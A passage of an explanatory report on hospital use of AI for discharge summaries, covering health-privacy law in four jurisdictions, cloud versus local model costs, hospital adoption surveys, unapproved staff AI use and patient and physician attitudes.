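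Whether the model fit the purpose for which GPs shared the data, COVID-19 research, depends largely on what it was meant to do. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes it as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic, which could fit. The researchers' announcement was about predicting healthcare needs in general, which is harder to call COVID-19 research. Privacy was also a concern, and Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, cites experts who warned that records without names can still identify people.

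medConfidential took the matter to the Information Commissioner in July 2025. A year later NHS England's page still described Foresight as paused, and the question of whether the training was lawful appears to be unresolved. The security of the environment did not save the project, because the doctors' main objection was to the purpose. If the example hospital wants to train on records that GPs or other hospitals supplied, it should ask them before the training starts.

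### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats medical information as sensitive. A hospital may use it only for a specific purpose and where there is a real need. If the hospital relies on consent, the patient must agree separately to this use. The law has no special legal basis for research, so a vendor that wants training data generally needs patients' consent or data that nobody can trace back to them.

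China's rules on where health data is stored and sent are stricter than Europe's. Health-ministry measures from 2018 require health data to stay on servers in China unless it passes a security review. Under rules from March 2024, an organisation that sends sensitive information about 10,000 or more people abroad in a calendar year generally needs a government security assessment. At 55 discharges a day, the discharge tool would reach that number in about six months. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has likewise limited transfers of health data on more than 10,000 Americans to China and five other countries, even if the data has been de-identified.

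OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a hospital there needs a Chinese model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the model in Bonn's pilot, and Chinese hospitals quickly began running it on their own servers. Within months, nearly 90 leading hospitals in more than 20 provinces and regions had installed DeepSeek's models, according to *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*. In a 2025 commentary in *JAMA*, Zeng and colleagues put the total at 300 or more hospitals of all kinds and warned that the models produce plausible but false statements.

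*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists how 20 of China's top-ranked hospitals use DeepSeek models. The People's Liberation Army General Hospital in Beijing runs R1 on Chinese-made Ascend chips and requires the data to stay in the hospital. Peking Union Medical College Hospital runs the full-size version. Peking University First Hospital combines a local R1 with Qwen-Plus, which Alibaba sells as a cloud service, for tasks such as reading literature and editing papers. A hospital with a local model may therefore still send some text outside. According to the review, these large hospitals' methods may not suit most others, which have less money and fewer engineers.

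Privacy was part of the appeal of deploying DeepSeek locally. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), a letter from neurosurgeons at Peking Union, lists privacy, cost and interpretability as the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals.

There is little evidence on safety. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* examined public information about 58 models in China's top 100 hospitals, most of them meant to help with clinical decisions such as diagnosis. Hospitals had clearly reported an assessment before deployment for 21 of the models (36%) and published results for 13 (22%). They had named possible risks and ways to deal with them for only five (9%). Hospitals may have run tests that they never announced, so these figures are a better measure of what hospitals disclosed than of how careful they were. Even so, they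 contrast sharply with Bonn, where a one-week pilot had five approvals.

It is also unclear who would pay if a model's mistake harmed a patient. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* found that Chinese news from February to June 2025 showed public worry about the safety and reliability of AI-assisted diagnosis, but it found no malpractice dispute over DeepSeek so far. Such a case could take more than a few months of use to appear.

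For privacy, where a model runs matters more than where its developer is based. Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek's own chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Six months later, Bonn ran a DeepSeek model on its isolated server, also under the GDPR.

### Four systems compared

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the discharge tool | HIPAA's treatment purpose | GDPR legal basis plus an Article 9 condition | The same two, plus implied consent under the duty of confidentiality | Consent or another ground in the 2021 law, with a specific need |
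| Where the data may go | No HIPAA limit; a separate rule restricts bulk transfers to six countries | Abroad only with an adequacy decision or safeguards; countries may require EU storage | Abroad only under similar rules | Stays in China; large exports need a security assessment |
| Route for training data | Authorisation, research waiver, limited data set or de-identification | Consent or research law; EHDS permits from 2029 | Consent, section 251 approval or de-identified data in a secure environment | Consent or anonymised data |
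| Patient opt-out | No general right; a hospital may refuse most requests | EHDS opt-out from 2029, with exceptions | National opt-out in England, for identifiable data used beyond a patient's own care | No national scheme; patients may withdraw consent |

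## How can a hospital choose between cloud and local AI?

HIPAA allows the example hospital to run its discharge tool in the cloud or on its own computers, so the choice depends on accuracy, cost and risk. The hospital could turn on its EHR vendor's built-in tool, or buy a separate tool that uses a cloud model under a BAA. It could also run a local model, or do most of the work locally and send some tasks to a cloud model.

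| | Built into the EHR | Separate cloud tool | Local model | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Depends on the EHR vendor's model | Can use the strongest models | Usually somewhat lower | Depends on which tasks go out |
| Main cost | EHR vendor's fee | Tool vendor's fee | Staff | Staff and a vendor's fee |
| Wait for a draft | Usually seconds | Usually seconds | Up to a minute or more on older hardware | Varies by task |
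| Staff needs | Lowest | Contracts and the EHR connection | Running and updating the model | Both of these |
| New companies that hold PHI | Perhaps a model supplier | Tool vendor and its suppliers | None, if the hospital runs everything | Cloud vendor and its suppliers |
| Ease of leaving | Hard, because the tool comes with the EHR | Easier if the tool connects through SMART | Easy to change models, but the hardware is already paid for | Easier if either part can do the other's work |

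Every option stops working if the EHR goes down, because the tool has no chart to read. A local model should keep working when an outside company fails, a concern since the Change Healthcare outage. But the example hospital's EHR vendor hosts its records, so even a local model would lose access to the charts if the internet connection failed. The hospital's own server can also fail, and a spare would double the hardware cost.

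The wait for a local draft depends heavily on the hardware. The Bonn server would take about 80 seconds to generate a draft with its reasoning, plus time to process a long chart. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to the slow links between the server's older GPUs and note that some newer models fit on a single GPU. Alkiek and colleagues consider a wait of over a minute too long for a clinician between patient visits. The wait matters less at discharge, because the physician can request the draft and come back to it.

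Whether a mix of local and cloud AI is a good compromise depends largely on how the hospital divides the work. The usual method sends a question to the cloud when the local model seems likely to get it wrong. In a hospital, those questions would often involve the longest and most unusual charts, which are also the easiest to trace to a patient. Alternatively, the local model could pick out the relevant facts and send only those to the cloud. The summary would then lack any fact the local model missed, and the best small model in the dental-notes study missed about 21%. The extract would still be PHI, so the hospital would need a BAA with the cloud provider as well as a server for the local model.

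### The cost of 20,000 summaries in the cloud

Suppose each summary requires 50,000 input tokens, enough for a complicated stay and some older notes, and 1,000 output tokens. With prices per million tokens, the model fee for one summary is

*c* = (50,000 × input price + 1,000 × output price) ÷ 1,000,000.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists prices of $2 for input and $10 for output. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, 60% less than Fable 5.1.

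| Model | Fee per summary | Fee for 20,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.11 | $2,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.22 | $4,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.55 | $11,000 |

Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States, which would add $220 a year with Sonnet. Reasoning tokens also count as output, so using 5,000 per summary would add $1,000.

Input makes up about 91% of the fee, so sending less of the chart saves money as well as protecting privacy. With 8,000 input tokens per summary, Sonnet would cost about $520 a year. An agent costs more because it may reread the chart at every step. Having Opus read the chart ten times would cost $2.00 per patient at the normal input price, or about $0.34 if Anthropic caches the text (stores it for a few minutes for reuse). The hospital should check that its BAA covers caching.

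These fees are a small part of what a hospital pays for a finished tool. If the vendor charges $200,000 a year, Sonnet's $2,200 is about 1% of that.

### When does a local model become cheaper?

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) finds the break-even time at which total spending on a local model equals spending on a cloud model. The same comparison gives a break-even volume, the number of summaries a year at which the two cost the same:

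*n* = (*H* ÷ *L* + *S* + *P*) ÷ *c*

Here *H* is the price of the hardware, *L* its life in years, *S* the yearly cost of the extra staff time a local model needs, and *P* the yearly cost of power.

The study prices four Nvidia A100 GPUs at $60,000 and sixteen at $240,000. Both prices work out to exactly $15,000 per GPU, so they may leave out the rest of the server. Suppose the hardware lasts five years, each GPU and its share of the cooling draw half a kilowatt, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, as in the study. Suppose also that an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends a quarter of their time on the model.

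| | One GPU | Four GPUs | Sixteen GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per year | $3,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Power per year | $700 | $2,600 | $10,500 |
| Staff per year | $37,500 | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Total per year | $41,200 | $52,100 | $96,000 |
| Break-even against Sonnet 5.5 | 374,000 summaries | 474,000 | 873,000 |
| Break-even against Opus 5.5 | 187,000 summaries | 237,000 | 436,000 |

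One GPU could hold a model of about 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, and sixteen could run one as large as Kimi K2. With four GPUs, the example hospital would need nearly 24 times its current number of discharges to break even against Sonnet. Staff costs account for most of the difference between local and cloud costs. If the engineer's time were free, one GPU would cost $3,700 a year, which is less than Opus but more than Sonnet.

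A local model compares better on cost when many tools share it. By the study's estimate, a four-GPU server can produce about 253 million tokens a month, while the discharge tool would write fewer than 2 million. Bonn shares its costs across the whole hospital, and Nowak and colleagues suggest that open models could also replace expensive dictation licences. Longer prompts also favour a local model. At Duke's median fee of $1.51 for a task on a patient's whole history, the four-GPU server would break even at about 34,500 tasks a year, if it could handle prompts that long.

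When cloud prices fall, the break-even volume rises in proportion. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, which raised the four-GPU break-even from about 190,000 summaries to 237,000. If prices halved every year, the break-even volume would be 16 times higher in the fifth year than in the first, and the hospital would still be paying for hardware bought at the old price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports a 40% saving on typical work, partly because the model uses fewer tokens, but a discharge tool would save less because the chart is just as long. Prices can also rise. Google planned to raise Gemini 4 Argon's introductory rates to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

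Cost is therefore a poor reason for the example hospital to run the model locally. It could test the EHR vendor's tool and a separate cloud tool on the same 200 past discharges, and choose the EHR vendor's unless the other makes clearly fewer serious mistakes. The EHR vendor already holds every chart, so its tool probably creates the fewest new copies of patient data. The hospital should keep the 200 test cases so it can quickly evaluate a replacement if it later wants to switch. A local model makes more sense for a hospital that already runs GPU servers or cannot get acceptable terms on how long a vendor keeps prompts.

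### What hospitals have chosen

Most American hospitals use generative AI, which produces text or other content. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025. They estimate that 77% used it, most often to write notes from recorded conversations (73%). About 34% used AI to write discharge summaries for patients, and 67% of those relied solely on their EHR vendor's tool.

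Adoption of generative AI built into the EHR nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 survey counted only generative AI built into the EHR.

EHR vendors' lead over other AI sources is largest for tasks that depend on the patient's chart, but only 17% of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot got one from their EHR vendor, alone or alongside another source. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* suggests that hospitals may therefore choose integrated tools for some tasks and standalone tools for others.

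The survey questions Richwine and colleagues used don't cover whether a model runs in the cloud or locally. Among hospitals with generative AI, 29% reported developing their own tools, but the researchers think most of these were commercial models with the hospital's own prompts or other changes. The reasons for choosing a local model come mainly from people who build local models. Nowak and colleagues write that hospitals in many countries do not allow clinical data in outside language models. Alkiek and colleagues also cite lower fees and the ability to work offline.

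There is little evidence on how long approval takes, and Nowak and colleagues do not say how long it took in Bonn. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, provide indirect evidence. They asked whether hospitals did three checks on most of their predictive AI, one for accuracy, one for bias and one after launch. Of hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one, 61% already used it and 18% planned to. Careful review may have delayed some hospitals by about a year, though hospitals that did none of the checks were the slowest.

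### Rural and independent hospitals

Hospitals that belong to a larger system have adopted AI much faster than independent ones. Everson and colleagues give these shares of hospitals using generative AI in the EHR in 2024:

| Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital system members and independent hospitals | 38.5% | 16.3% |
| Urban and rural hospitals | 35.5% | 25.4% |
| Large and small hospitals | 42.4% | 26.8% |
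| Epic and Oracle customers | 48.8% | 15.6% |

The gap was wider for predictive AI, such as sepsis alerts. Healthcare Dive reports that 86% of hospitals in health systems used it in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

Rural location does not seem to be the cause. When Everson and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, rural and independent hospitals were about as likely as others to use generative AI or plan to within a year, while Epic customers remained 22 percentage points ahead of Oracle customers. In the 2025 data, Richwine and colleagues again found no clear effect of rural location, but hospitals in health systems were 16 percentage points ahead of independent hospitals after adjustment. The two analyses may differ on independent hospitals because the earlier one also adjusted for experience with predictive AI, which independent hospitals often lack.

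A small hospital is unlikely to solve this problem by running its own model. With 1,000 discharges a year, it would pay about $110 in Sonnet fees, or $41,200 for one GPU and a quarter of an engineer's time. Its main difficulty is reviewing a contract, connecting the tool and testing it, which takes nearly as long for 1,000 patients as for 20,000. The end of AI model cards adds to that work. Small hospitals could share the work by using one standard BAA and one set of test results. Many rural hospitals already prefer light tools for documentation and scheduling to large overhauls, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 ways rural hospitals are using AI to boost access*.

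### Staff who use unapproved tools

Strict rules can push staff towards tools that nobody has checked. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that nearly three quarters of health-care organisations at least sometimes deploy AI tools that IT has not formally approved. The figure comes from a survey of 250 American health-care leaders by Imprivata, which sells login-control software and so benefits from concern about unapproved tools. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which 70% of 151 leaders had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge. Both surveys count leaders who knew of at least one case, so they do not show how many employees use such tools.

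In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson and Holmén (2026) examined why physicians use unapproved AI, analysing written answers from a survey of 357 physicians in the winter of 2023–24. Physicians used it for second opinions, rare cases, letters to patients and keeping up with research, and some were just curious. Many were trying to reduce their workload or make up for gaps in the hospital's systems. Petersson and Holmén conclude that hospitals should not rely on bans alone.

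Privacy law only partly explains why physicians use public chatbots. A physician may also use one because the approved software is poor or the hospital has not bought any. Some uses, such as asking in general about a drug's side effects, involve no patient data.

Scout's rapid spread at Duke shows that staff want a useful approved tool, but it doesn't show whether they stopped using public chatbots. The example hospital could check this for its own staff by counting connections from its network to public chatbots for a month before and a month after it launches the discharge tool. The count would miss use on personal phones, so the hospital should also survey staff anonymously.

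### Do privacy rules delay useful care?

Critics of strict privacy rules argue that patients lose when a helpful tool waits for approval. Foresight, the model that NHS England paused, may be an example, but nobody has yet shown that it improves care. American adoption figures also count against the claim that privacy rules are a major obstacle. In 2024, 56% of hospitals had generative AI in the EHR or expected to have it within a year, and in 2025, 61% had it. Adoption might still have been faster under looser rules.

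The harm that rules prevent is also hard to measure, because a leak that never happens leaves no record. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a leak in Ontario in September 2024, when an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists. It joined through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Removing former staff from the invitation, or blocking unapproved note-takers, would have prevented the leak.

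Whether a privacy review is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and how much it reduces the risk of a leak. As a rough example, suppose a review delays the discharge tool by six months, and the tool would have saved a physician five minutes on each of 10,000 summaries in that time. At $150 an hour, the delay costs about $125,000. If a leak of 20,000 records would cost $10 million, and the review lowers the yearly chance of one by one percentage point, it saves an average of $100,000 a year and pays for itself in 15 months. A review that took two years, or produced paperwork without reducing the risk, would be much harder to justify.

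Delaying a tool that prevents deaths can do far more harm than delaying other tools, so a hospital should review an effective sepsis alert before a drafting tool. It can also shorten the wait without lowering its standards, for example by reviewing the contract while clinicians test the tool on synthetic charts.

### What patients and physicians want

Most American patients want to know when AI is involved in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In the survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI use. When asked about specific tasks, 81% wanted to be told about AI use in diagnosis, 72% in note-taking and 56% in scheduling. Pew did not include discharge summaries in those questions, but note-taking is probably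 the closest task.

In the same survey, 53% of patients thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI, and 63% wanted more say. Only 16% knew of a provider using AI in their care, and 46% were unsure.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a second report on the survey, found that about half of adults expect AI to make health information less secure. For tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% are uncomfortable with AI and 30% are comfortable, but 78% accept it for translation, mostly with a human check. This suggests that patients might accept an AI-drafted summary if a physician reviews it.

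Physicians use AI far more than patients realise. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians early in 2026 and reported 81% "awareness or use" of AI. That includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72% used AI. The most common use was summarising research, which may involve no patient data, but 28% used it to summarise charts and 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

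Physicians share some of their patients' concerns. Privacy was the only one of ten areas where more physicians expected AI to do harm than expected it to do good. Among physicians, 71% were worried about patient privacy when a tool came from outside their institution, compared with 42% when it came from their own. This is another reason to offer staff an approved tool.

The two groups seem to differ most on disclosure. The AMA asked physicians to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to use it. Clear rules on liability came first, and requirements to tell patients about AI came last, just behind requirements for consent. The question was about the physicians' own trust, so their answers do not show that they oppose telling patients.

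The example hospital could meet most of the demand for disclosure with a sentence on each discharge summary saying that AI drafted the text and a named physician checked it. It could also let patients decline before the tool opens their chart. If 2% declined, physicians would write about 400 summaries a year themselves, or roughly one a day.
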